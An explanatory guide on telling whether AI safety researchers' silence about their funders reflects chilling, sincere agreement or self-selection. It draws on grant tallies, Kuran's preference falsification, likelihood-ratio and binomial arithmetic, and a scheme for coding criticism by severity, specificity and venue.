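# How to tell whether funders silence AI safety researchers or the researchers agree with them

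## Who funds AI safety research and why silence is ambiguous

AI safety research studies how to keep highly capable AI systems from causing serious harm, either by pursuing goals their makers did not intend or by helping someone build a weapon. People disagree about what the field covers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten large conferences, and counted a paper as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. By that definition, safety research made up 0.5% of the papers these conferences accepted in 2020, and its share had reached 6.4% by 2025. Silva, a critic of the field, objects that the definition excludes harms AI already causes, above all to Black people, but it is close to what the field's main funders pay for.

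AI safety researchers work at nonprofits, universities, AI companies and a few government bodies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, designs safeguards meant to work even when an AI system tries to get round them. Percy Liang at Stanford University built Cybench, a test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make some of the most capable models, have their own safety teams, and the UK AI Security Institute does research and gives grants. The dedicated workforce is small, around a thousand people in 2025.

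### Where the money comes from

Researchers inside AI companies draw salaries from the firms whose products they study. The companies also pay for some outside work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies. Nonprofits and many university groups depend on grants and have few places to apply. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to enter the field, names four grantmakers, listing Coefficient Giving first.

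Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a running tally of this grant money, last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder and has an online platform where anyone can read the proposals. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the totals and shares are calculated from the rows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
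| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient Giving thus supplied nearly three quarters of the listed money in 2025. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026, even though its own giving more than doubles, because other funders' giving is growing faster. Much of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records a far larger pledge from the foundation, $25 billion for causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. Longview mostly advises rich donors on where to give. More donors may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting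 on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American giving of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic had listed its shares by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

These numbers are rough. Manifund calls many of them best guesses from public information and warns that some money appears in two rows. For example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and has its own row. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding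 in 2025. Using the smaller number lowers the share for that year only from 72% to 69%.

A bigger reservation is that the tally covers only grants, so it omits most government money and the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety staff. Coefficient's 54% is a share of philanthropy, and a safety researcher at Google DeepMind may never need philanthropic funding.

### The donor behind the funder

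Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The organisation began as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and most older sources use that name. In its press release on the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it had moved from working mainly with one donor to supporting several. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, out of more than $1 billion for all causes.

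Coefficient Giving's staff find and assess possible grants, and Good Ventures can decline them. A researcher therefore has to consider both the programme officer and the donor, who may not support a project the officer likes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but be a poor fit for Good Ventures, which had already withdrawn from several areas in 2024.

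Moskovitz's money also reaches researchers by other routes, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The investor Jaan Tallinn has long financed the fund, and Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026. According to Manifund, $29.0 million of the $63.1 million the fund recommended in its main round that year comes from Moskovitz. A grantee who leaves Coefficient for that fund may therefore still depend on his money.

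Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, so each dollar from another funder can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. It argued that varied funding helps with political positioning, since a group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having visibly European funders. Grantees may also want room to disagree with their funders, though Coefficient does not mention this motive.

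Some organisations have several major funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's principal supporters. But if one funder supplies more than half of a pool of grants, at least one of the organisations that rely on that pool for their income must get more than half of its income from that funder.

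### One silence, three explanations

There is a common impression that researchers who depend on this money seldom criticise its source sharply and under their own names, but nobody appears to have published a systematic count.

Ana, an invented researcher, works on interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a neural network. Her nonprofit gets 60% of its budget from one foundation. In March the foundation announces that it will stop supporting groups that campaign for a halt to AI development. Outsiders criticize the decision online for weeks. Ana posts about her own research as usual and never mentions the decision.

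Perhaps Ana thinks the decision is a bad mistake. She wrote half a page saying so, then remembered that the nonprofit's grant comes up for renewal in June and deleted it. This is called chilling, which means that researchers withhold or soften a critical view because they fear losing present or future funding. The definition includes future funding because someone with no grant today may be hoping for one next year. The worry is not new in the field and came up in a 2021 dispute over a critical paper.

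Or perhaps Ana read the foundation's reasons and found them convincing, in which case she had no criticism to suppress. Researchers who agree with a funder rarely criticize it or its positions because they have few criticisms of either.

It is also possible that Ana agreed with the foundation long before it paid her. As a student she already thought campaigning for a halt was a waste of effort, which is partly why the foundation's scholarship appealed to her and why its staff liked her application so much. A classmate who thought the opposite went to work for a campaign group and never applied. Self-selection means that people who already share a funder's views are more likely to seek and get its money. In this case Ana is sincere and nobody has pressured her, but the foundation's money has still affected which opinions the field contains, because it helped her, and not her classmate, stay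 in research.

An outsider can't tell these stories apart, because each produces the same posts in March and April, with the same gap in them. The stories can also be true together. Ana might have joined because she liked the foundation's general outlook, agree with nine of its last ten decisions, and stay quiet about the tenth. She might also have been busy, or thought she didn't know enough about the question to comment.

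### Preference falsification

Chilling is closely related to preference falsification, a term the economist Timur Kuran coined for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In a passage from his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, Kuran describes it as choosing a public preference, the one conveyed to others, that differs from the private preference the person would express without the pressure.

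Kuran told the interviewer in Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020) that preference falsification is "not simply going quiet". It can also mean arguing publicly for the side one privately opposes. Ana would be doing this if she published a post praising the foundation's decision while telling friends that it was a disaster. A later reader could compare the post with a private email or with what Ana says in her next job. If she stayed silent, there would be no public statement to compare, and her silence would fit any opinion she might have, including none. Kuran's concept is also broader than chilling in one respect, since it includes social pressure of every kind and not just fear about money.

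In one of Kuran's examples, members of a university economics department freely voiced doubts in private about how it proposed to recruit, but nobody raised them at the meeting where the department had to decide. Keeping quiet at a meeting like that amounts to going along with the proposal. Not posting online is different, because nobody treats a researcher's failure to post as a vote.

Kuran told Hidden Brain that some communist governments in Eastern Europe jailed few people in their later years because an occasional visible penalty was enough to keep the rest in line. A grantee has far less at stake, but by the same reasoning, a funder that hardly ever withdraws a grant could still have nervous grantees. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements by Wentworth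 that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. Other grantees will have read about this, although it is a single case, and the fund's stated reason was its values, so it doesn't prove that grantees lose money for criticising funders.

Later claims to have hidden one's views also need careful reading. After the communist governments fell, a *New York Times* reporter went to Prague to see how the Communists were faring and could not find any. People who had built careers in the party now said they had only pretended to support it. Some surely had, but others had believed in it and now had every reason to deny it, and Kuran concedes that the two groups are hard to tell apart afterwards. Similarly, a researcher who moves to a rival camp and then recalls years of fear may be telling the truth, or may be denying past beliefs that have become awkward.

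### What a consensus is worth

The answer matters most to people outside the field who rely on it. Legislators and journalists usually cannot check whether a safety technique works or how likely a catastrophe is, so they go by what most researchers say. How much they can trust it depends on whether the researchers would say so if they thought otherwise.

Suppose that forty grantees of one foundation publicly endorse its research priorities. Their endorsements are strong evidence that the priorities are good if each grantee examined the alternatives carefully and would have objected to bad priorities. If fear shaped the statements, some grantees are hiding doubts, and a reader should give the endorsements less weight. But a reader who dismisses honest, well-founded endorsements as bought ignores good evidence.

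Funders themselves need to know whether researchers' silence means agreement. Coefficient Giving has said that it accounts for a large share of the field's philanthropy and that other funders can correct its blind spots. It also admits that it was slow to act on the rising value of technical safety work. If any grantees foresaw that mistake and said nothing, their silence prolonged the delay.

Self-selection needs a different correction from chilling. The forty grantees mean what they say, but the foundation chose them partly because they already believed it, so their agreement is closer to one judgement than to forty separate ones. An anonymous survey of the grantees would not help, because they would give the same answers in private. The missing opinions are those of people who never applied, such as Ana's classmate.

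## What each explanation predicts and how to code the record

Suppose a foundation supports 200 researchers, and in one year ten of them criticise it sharply in public. The observed rate of criticism is 5%. That rate depends on two numbers nobody can see directly. The holding rate, h, is the share of the group that privately holds a critical view. The voicing rate, v, is the share of those critics who state the view publicly under their own names. The observed rate is the product:

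observed criticism = h × v

If h is 5% and v is 100%, the group contains ten critics, all of whom speak, and the other 190 researchers agree with the funders. If h is 25% and v is 20%, the group contains fifty critics, of whom ten speak and forty keep quiet, perhaps from fear. If h is 50% and v is 10%, ten critics still speak, but ninety keep quiet. The public record is the same in all three cases, so studying the ten who spoke can't show whether silent critics exist.

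### Finding a case where only one number moves

We can separate v from h by finding a situation in which v should change and h should not. Suppose the same 200 people no longer need the foundation's money, and the rate of criticism rises from 5% to 20%. If nobody's opinion has changed, v has quadrupled. Since v cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 25% before, and h was at least 20%. So at least 40 of the researchers were already critics, and at least 30 of them were silent. If the rate stays at 5%, fear was probably holding back very few.

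Real events seldom change v alone. A researcher who leaves for a rival organisation gets new colleagues and may come to think worse of the old funder, which raises h. Money can also lower h, because someone who spends three years on a foundation's favourite approach may end up sincerely believing in it, even though the grant produced that belief. A good test therefore needs evidence that the person held the critical view earlier, such as a dated email.

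Even without fear, v would be below 100%, because most people never publish most of their opinions. If researchers with no stake in the foundation publish 40% of their critical views about it, then without fear twenty of the fifty critics in the example would have spoken publicly instead of ten. Fear then accounts for ten of the forty silent critics, and ordinary reticence for the other thirty. The way to measure chilling is therefore to compare v with the voicing rate of similar people who have nothing to lose, rather than with 100%.

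### What the five tests should show

Five comparisons come close to varying only v. The table shows the result to expect from each comparison if one explanation accounted for everything. It includes a fourth explanation, general politeness, because researchers who are gentle with everybody will also be gentle with their funders.

| Test | Chilling | Genuine agreement | Self-selection | General politeness |
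|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after leaving a funded role | More criticism once the person no longer needs the funder, including of things they saw while funded | Little change | Little change, and similar views before the first grant | Little change |
| Funded against unfunded researchers | Less criticism from the funded, with a gap that widens with dependence | Little gap between people who know the subject equally well | Less criticism from the funded, with a gap that predates the grant | No gap |
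| Sensitive against merely hard topics | Silence on sensitive topics, open argument on hard ones | Open support for the funder on sensitive topics, hesitation on hard ones | The same as agreement among the funded, with critics among those who never applied | Mild wording about any named person or group, funder or not |
| Private against public statements | Harsher in private, and more so about the funder than about others | The same view in both | The same view in both | Harsher in private about everyone |
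| Changes in funding | Less criticism when money is in prospect, more when it has gone for good | No change | Individuals stay the same, but the mix of people shifts over years | No change |

A signature is a pattern that is much more likely under one explanation than under another. Several explanations in the table share predictions, so a result can distinguish an explanation from one rival but not from another. For example, a gap between what researchers say privately and publicly is evidence against agreement, but politeness also produces such a gap. To rule out politeness, an investigator has to look at how the same people talk about a powerful organisation that does not pay them.

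Comparing funded with unfunded people has a similar weakness. *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* examined what authors had published about the safety of a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs. Among authors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial ties to the manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. Companies may have kept paid doctors quiet, or sought out doctors who already liked the drugs. Doctors may also have come to like the drugs while working on them. Only the authors' opinions from before the first payment could help separate these explanations.

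In AI safety, selection can start with the funder. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. Part of the work was "active grantmaking", in which a grantmaker may write up a proposal for a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders. A founder who says yes has accepted the funder's plan before receiving any money.

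Sometimes one event supports two explanations. In a comment on *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, a post about people's reluctance to criticise, a reader recalls applying to an organisation committed to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and being turned down for not being convinced of it. The rejection is selection by belief, but the reader also concluded that people who hide their doubts about longtermism for fear of losing opportunities had been more right than they seemed. Once a field is known to select by belief, people already in it have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

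### How much a result should count

A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should move a reader. It is the probability of that result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The reader's new odds are their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

Take an anonymous survey of thirty of the foundation's researchers, and assume that everyone answers honestly. If h is 5%, the survey should find one or two critics. If h is 25%, it should find seven or eight. Suppose it finds six. Each critic is five times as likely under the chilling version (25% against 5%), and each of the other 24 respondents is slightly less likely (75% against 95%). The likelihood ratio is

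(0.25 / 0.05)⁶ × (0.75 / 0.95)²⁴ ≈ 54

A reader who began with even odds should now favour chilling by 54 to 1. The test is fair because a different count could have favoured agreement. With only two critics in the survey, the same calculation would have favoured agreement by 30 to 1, and with four the ratio would have been 1.3, which is almost no evidence.

The figure of 54 compares only two precise versions of the explanations. Someone who thinks h is 15% and v is 33% believes that some researchers are afraid and most agree, and would expect four or five critics. The calculation also treats the thirty respondents as independent, although ten of them may share an office and a set of opinions. And it shows only that hidden critics exist, since the survey would look the same if politeness kept them quiet.

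Ratios from different tests multiply only when the tests are independent. Five tests that each favoured chilling by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. Now take Ben, an invented colleague of Ana's. Ben loses a grant, leaves the nonprofit and starts writing without funding. He then attacks the foundation for refusing to support campaigners, a complaint he had made for years in private emails. Ben is a leaver, an unfunded critic, a speaker on a sensitive topic, a private dissenter and a case of changed funding. He supports chilling in every row of the table, and he is still one man. The correct sum asks how much each new result adds once the earlier one is known:

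ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × P(B given A, if chilling) / P(B given A, if agreement)

Anyone who already knows that Ben left and attacked the foundation will expect to find him among the unfunded critics under either explanation, so the last fraction is close to 1.

A real case of this kind is a 2024 online argument between Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, and Dustin Moskovitz about Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas. Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". Although this remark came from the donor, it adds little to what Habryka had already said. Moskovitz was writing about the staff of Open Philanthropy, not its grantees, and he said he was relying on Habryka's reading of their feelings because he did not work in the office.

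An analyst can guard against double counting by listing the people behind each result and repeating the sum with each person left out in turn. If the conclusion no longer holds without one of them, the evidence supports it only for that person.

### Two ways to misread silence

*Criticism Thread*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many grantees and funders write, notes that the forum seems to have few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy. Its author sensibly invited people to post some. The lack of criticism doesn't prove that people are afraid to criticize.

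In the opening example, silence doesn't help distinguish agreement from chilling. Any given researcher has a 95% chance of staying silent under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who believes in chilling could keep counting quiet months as support indefinitely, particularly since fear would also explain why nobody gives examples of fear. Before looking at the evidence, that person should write down a result that would count against chilling, such as an anonymous survey that finds no more criticism than people already publish.

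Finding one critic doesn't settle the matter, though funders and their defenders are prone to the reverse mistake of thinking it does. With a voicing rate of 20%, the chilling explanation predicts ten named critics among the 200 researchers, so finding ten is consistent with it. The useful facts are who the critics are, what they criticize and how much they stand to lose.

Open Philanthropy's staff once compiled examples of its employees and grantees criticising leading AI companies, because some people doubted that this was common. The list, which staff described as a convenience sample, did answer that doubt, but it is no evidence about whether grantees feel free to criticise Open Philanthropy itself. It also included two journalists at an outlet that Open Philanthropy had never funded, as staff acknowledged when a reader asked. Since even a funder can misidentify its own grantees, outsiders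 need a careful procedure for identifying them.

### Measuring dependence

Dependence is the share of a person's or organisation's income that comes from one funder, including money they hope to get. For an organisation, the starting figure is the funder's share of income over the past three years. For a salaried researcher, it is the employer's share. Ana's nonprofit gets 60% of its budget directly from the foundation. If another 10% comes from small grants made by a training organisation that gets four fifths of its own money from the same foundation, that adds eight points of indirect dependence, for a total of 68%.

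Most of the direct figures come from funders' own grant lists. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has a database with the "vast majority" of its grants. Coefficient leaves out a few because publishing them could endanger a grantee's safety or privacy, or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. It usually publishes an entry within a few months but sometimes waits for the grantee's announcement. Some entries cover several grants, and contracts may or may not appear.

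A name missing from the database therefore doesn't prove that someone is unfunded. The gaps are not random either, since politically exposed grantees may also have the most reason to be careful about what they say. An analyst should write "no published grant" and search again six months later.

Smaller funders also publish lists. EA Funds is a group of small grantmaking funds, and *EA Funds has a public grants database* announced a table of the fund, project, recipient and amount for each grant it makes public. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations to a donor, which the fund can withdraw, as the John Wentworth case shows. Three of its twelve evaluators that year chose to stay anonymous, so an applicant could not be sure of offending none of them. *EA Grants Database* describes a site that combines many such lists. Soon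 after its launch, users noticed that it showed no Coefficient grants after September and that its smallest grants looked like errors. The developer fixed both problems, but anyone who had downloaded the data a week earlier would still have the faulty version, so it is wise to record the date of every download.

American tax filings help with the other half of the fraction. A private foundation's annual return, Form 990-PF, lists its grants by recipient and amount. A charity's Form 990 gives its total revenue, although the public copy normally omits donors' names. These forms can appear more than a year after the money is given. They also obscure the source of gifts made through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's advice, because they list the charity as the giver.

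Total revenue matters because it shows what share of a grantee's funding a grant provides. Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. That suggests heavy dependence, but calculating a percentage would require Redwood's yearly budget and the number of years the grant covers. Sometimes the grantee discloses its main funder. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, opens by stating that Coefficient is the organisation's primary funder and the author's former employer.

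Indirect money is harder to trace. Coefficient Giving advises more than twenty individual donors on AI safety and has occasionally matched other funders' gifts one for one. A donor may therefore have funded a grantee because Coefficient recommended it. If the donor or grantee has said so publicly, the grant counts as indirect dependence on Coefficient. Otherwise, the analyst can only mark the link as unknown.

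Money that an organisation only hopes to receive leaves no record. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to grow. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. An organisation that has never received a dollar from any of them may already be careful about what it says about Anthropic. Workable signs that an organisation hopes for a funder's money are a renewal due within a year, a published application, or a project that fits one of the funder's open calls.

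Few people give out this money. In March 2026, Hazell, who was about to move from Coefficient to another funder, the Astralis Foundation, estimated that there were perhaps thirty to sixty full-time grantmakers worldwide. Hazell also says that grantmakers make introductions and refer candidates for jobs, and that people treat them differently because they can direct money. Someone who annoys one grantmaker could face consequences at another funder, so a separate field should record staff who have moved between funders and grantees.

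*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps such connections among twelve organisations that test AI systems. For example, Page Hedley of the evaluator Guidelight had earlier advised OpenAI and run Longview Philanthropy's AI programme. The map is a useful starting point, though Bak-Coleman built it with a lot of help from AI and calls it far from exhaustive. Under a rule Bak-Coleman borrows from METR, one of the twelve, a tie matters if a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. That is a good rule for choosing what to record, but a tie can damage trust without changing what anyone publishes, and the map contains no data on what people said.

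Finally, the same share of income can matter more to one person than to another. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* was written by someone who worked on LessWrong after a career in software and expected that offending every funder would at worst mean going back to industry. A philosopher whose visa is tied to the job has more to fear at the same 60% share. The coding sheet should therefore note whether the person could easily earn a living elsewhere.

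### Choosing the sensitive topics in advance

A funder-sensitive topic is one on which a public statement could plausibly cost the speaker a funder's support. The evidence that a topic is sensitive has to be something other than silence about it. An analyst who labels a topic sensitive because nobody discusses it, and then reports silence on sensitive topics, is reasoning in a circle.

A study of Wikipedia readers shows how to avoid this. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney tested whether people read fewer articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after June 2013, when news broke of mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency. The topics came from an existing government list. The Department of Homeland Security had flagged 48 terrorism-related terms, such as "al-Qaeda" and "Taliban", for its own monitoring of social media, according to Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People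 Less Likely to Read About Surveillance*.

Motherboard reports that traffic to those articles fell 20%, while *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a fall of nearly 30%. Traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive. The list of topics came from an agency that had another purpose for it, and the ratings came from the public, so Penney did not have to decide alone which topics would make people nervous.

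AI safety has comparable material. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it was leaving a handful of areas. It did not list them, but forum readers pieced together a partial list from what they knew. Coefficient Giving has also named some kinds of work that may not suit its main donor. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants in technical AI safety, describes 21 research areas, with a star on the funder's favourites and a dagger on those where it would set a high bar. These sources only suggest which views might offend a funder. A grantmaker might take offence at a public argument that a starred area is a dead end, or might want to hear it before spending more.

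Raters, perhaps ten people who neither receive nor seek the funder's money, should score each candidate topic on how likely a grantee would be to lose support for making a critical statement on it. They should also score how much expertise the topic demands and how much the field discusses it, so that the analyst can pair each sensitive topic with a safe one that is equally hard and prominent. For example, the analyst might pair "Was Good Ventures right to leave these areas?" with a strategic question on which the funder has no known position. The analyst should then publish the finished list, with a date, before collecting any statements.

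### Scoring the criticism

People who read the same forum can disagree about how much criticism it contains. In the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures, one commenter said the community directed more frustration at its largest donor than at any other donor. Another replied that they had never seen anyone but Habryka do this. The second commenter thought of Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy as quite separate, so had not counted complaints about the organisation.

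The target therefore needs its own field, with separate entries for the funder, its donor, a named staff member, a position the funder holds, and any other organisation. Three more fields can use a simple scale.

| Field | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Asks a question or suggests an improvement | Calls a decision or position wrong | Alleges serious harm, or that the target cannot be trusted |
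| Specificity | Makes a general complaint | Names a decision, event or policy | Also gives evidence a reader can check |
| Venue | Private or closed to outsiders | Public, without a real name | Public, under a real name |

On this scale, sharp public criticism could be defined as a 3 for severity, at least a 2 for specificity and a 3 for venue. The analyst should also publish the counts for milder criticism, because chilling includes softening. A funded researcher who would have written criticism rated 3 for severity may publish a 2 instead, and if the analyst counts only sharp criticism, that researcher will look the same as one who said nothing.

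The analyst should count people rather than posts, so that one prolific writer doesn't dominate the results. A convenient unit is one person in one year, scored by their most severe criticism of the funder. The denominator is everyone on the grant list, including those who never criticised anybody. The analyst should also count each person's public statements on all subjects, because silence about a funder means little if the person posts only twice a year.

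Each statement needs a dated copy because names and pages change. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast page about Open Philanthropy, notes that Moskovitz later deleted his forum account. His comments now appear as anonymous, so a coder who found them today would score their venue as a 2, although Moskovitz wrote them under his own name.

### Two coders who do not know the funding

A coder who suspects that grantees are timid may read a grantee's complaint as mild and an outsider's identical complaint as harsh. To prevent this, a third person removes names, employers, acknowledgements and funding disclosures from each statement, and two coders then score the texts separately. They settle their disagreements before anyone adds the funding data. A language model could do a first pass, as Silva's did with conference papers, but it may recognise a well-known writer's style as readily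 as a human would. Asking each coder to guess who funds the author tests whether the coding was blind, and guesses much better than chance show that it was not.

Raw agreement between coders flatters them when criticism is rare. Suppose each coder marks ten of 200 statements as sharp, but they pick the same statement only six times. They agree on those six and on 186 others, which is 96%. Yet two coders who each marked ten statements at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by giving the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

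κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.58, the coders share a rough idea of sharpness but still disagree about many of the cases that matter, so the analyst should probably write clearer rules with more examples before continuing. The analyst should also report the final kappa alongside the results.

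### A statement by Oliver Habryka

In the podcast episode on that page, Habryka argues that, from about mid-2023 or early 2024, Moskovitz's growing concern for reputation restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a listener summarised Habryka as thinking that Open Philanthropy would do fine without Good Ventures' limits. Habryka disagreed, writing that "my overall assessment of the net-effect of Open Phil actions is net bad". He added that he still thought so after allowing for Good Ventures, though with much less confidence. He cited how Open Philanthropy had handled the change at Good Ventures and many other serious mistakes, which he did not list.

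The target is Open Philanthropy, because Habryka deliberately separates it from its donor. Severity is a 3, because he says a large funder does more harm than good. His loss of confidence belongs in a note and does not lower the score. Specificity is a 2, for the one episode he names. A coder who considered the whole interview might give a 3, so the rules have to specify in advance whether a comment includes the page it appears on. Venue is a 3. With these scores, the statement counts as sharp public criticism.

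None of these scores depends on whether Habryka is right. His hosts call the interview one-sided, and another commenter objects that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected "reputation" as too narrow a description of his reasons.

Dependence takes more work to code. Habryka had written in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for all of Lightcone's programmes except LessWrong, so he had already lost funding and may have expected little more. The grant lists would show how much was left. In July 2026 Habryka launched a grantmaking platform, and its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, tentatively lists about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round. Jaan Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on another $10 million from other funders, and Moskovitz's contribution would supply half of that. The money is for applicants, not Habryka, but he now has a reason to want it for his platform.

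Habryka had already lost much of the funder's support when he made the earlier statement. An analyst who mistakenly attached the 2026 funding to it would record a dependent grantee attacking a funder, and might count this as evidence against chilling. Chilling predicts that people who have lost support will speak up, and agreement allows for a few dissenters of any kind, so the statement alone hardly favours either explanation. A better test would be to score what Habryka has written about Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy since July 2026 and see whether it has become milder while his remarks about other organisations have not.

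## What researchers say after leaving a funded role

It helps to score the same person twice, once while a funder pays them and again after they leave. Temperament, expertise and taste for argument mostly stay the same when people change jobs, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden change in what someone publishes. Suppose Ana, whose nonprofit depends on a foundation's money, takes a job at a government institute and a few months later publishes the half page of criticism she deleted in March. The most likely reason is that she no longer risks losing a grant.

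The analyst first lists everyone who left a funded role in a fixed period, such as 2023 to 2025. Archived staff pages and grant lists are the best sources, because a search for farewell essays finds only the people who wrote one. The analyst then scores what each person published in the two years before leaving and the two years after, on the same sensitive topics and using the same scales. Someone who published nothing stays on the list as a non-critic.

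Each researcher who left also needs to be compared with a teammate who stayed and posted about as often. Suppose one of twenty leavers sharply criticised the foundation before leaving and four did afterwards. If the number of critics among the twenty who stayed rose from one to three over the same period, the foundation probably did something that annoyed people in both groups, and leaving explains perhaps one of the three additional critics among the leavers. If the number among those who stayed remained at one, leaving may explain all three.

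It also matters when the foundation made the decision being criticized. A researcher who criticizes a decision made two years before they left knew about it while funded and kept quiet, which isn't true of one who criticizes a decision made last week.

### Twenty leavers

The binomial formula gives the probability that exactly k of n people are critics when each has the same chance h of being one:

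P(k) = C(n, k) × hᵏ × (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, which is 4,845 for four from twenty. Suppose that people who have left publish every sharp criticism they hold. If 5% hold one, as in the agreement version of the earlier example, the probability of finding exactly four critics is

4,845 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.013

If 25% hold one, as in the chilling version, it is

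4,845 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

If four of twenty researchers criticise their funder after leaving, that result is about 14 times as likely if funders silence researchers as it is if researchers agree with them. If only one of the twenty does, the result is about 18 times as likely under agreement (probability 0.38) as under silencing (0.021).

Both ratios assume that leavers are typical of the people they worked with. That is doubtful, because unhappy people may be both more critical and more likely to resign. Ajeya Cotra spent nine years at Open Philanthropy and led its technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. She told 80,000 Hours that effective altruism, the movement Open Philanthropy grew out of, had become less open and less scrupulous, and that this bothered her "a lot more" when her own job was going badly. If unhappiness raises the share of critics among leavers to 15% even when researchers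 agree with their funders, then finding four critics among twenty leavers is about as likely whether researchers agree or are being silenced.

People's ordinary reluctance to publish criticism matters just as much. If people who are free to speak publish only 40% of their criticisms, as in the earlier example, the expected rates fall to 2% if researchers agree with their funders and 10% if funding chills criticism.

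| Assumption | Leavers who speak, if agreement | Leavers who speak, if chilling | Result if 4 of 20 speak | Result if 1 of 20 speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free people publish every criticism | 5% | 25% | 14 to 1 for chilling | 18 to 1 for agreement |
| Unhappy people leave more often | 15% | 25% | About even | 6 to 1 for agreement |
| Free people publish 40% of their criticisms | 2% | 10% | 160 to 1 for chilling | About even |

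Silence from people who have left is strong evidence of agreement only if critics who are free to speak usually do. The middle row also favours chilling, because it keeps the chilling figure at 25%. If unhappy people also leave more often under chilling, so that 40% of leavers are critics, an analyst should expect eight to speak. Finding four would then favour agreement by about 5 to 1.

The count alone can't show which of these assumptions is right, so it also matters what people said before they left and what those who stayed say. Someone who was already complaining before resigning doesn't add to the rise in complaints. It also helps to look separately at people who left for reasons unrelated to the funder, such as a partner's new job or the end of a fixed-term post.

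### Leaving the payroll without leaving the money

Someone can stop working for a funder and still depend on its grants. Lukas Finnveden moved from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to Redwood Research in the summer of 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving still funds Redwood, so both jobs depend on the same funder. The analyst should code this move as a transfer and leave it out of the twenty. The same goes for Hazell's move from Coefficient to another funder, the Astralis Foundation.

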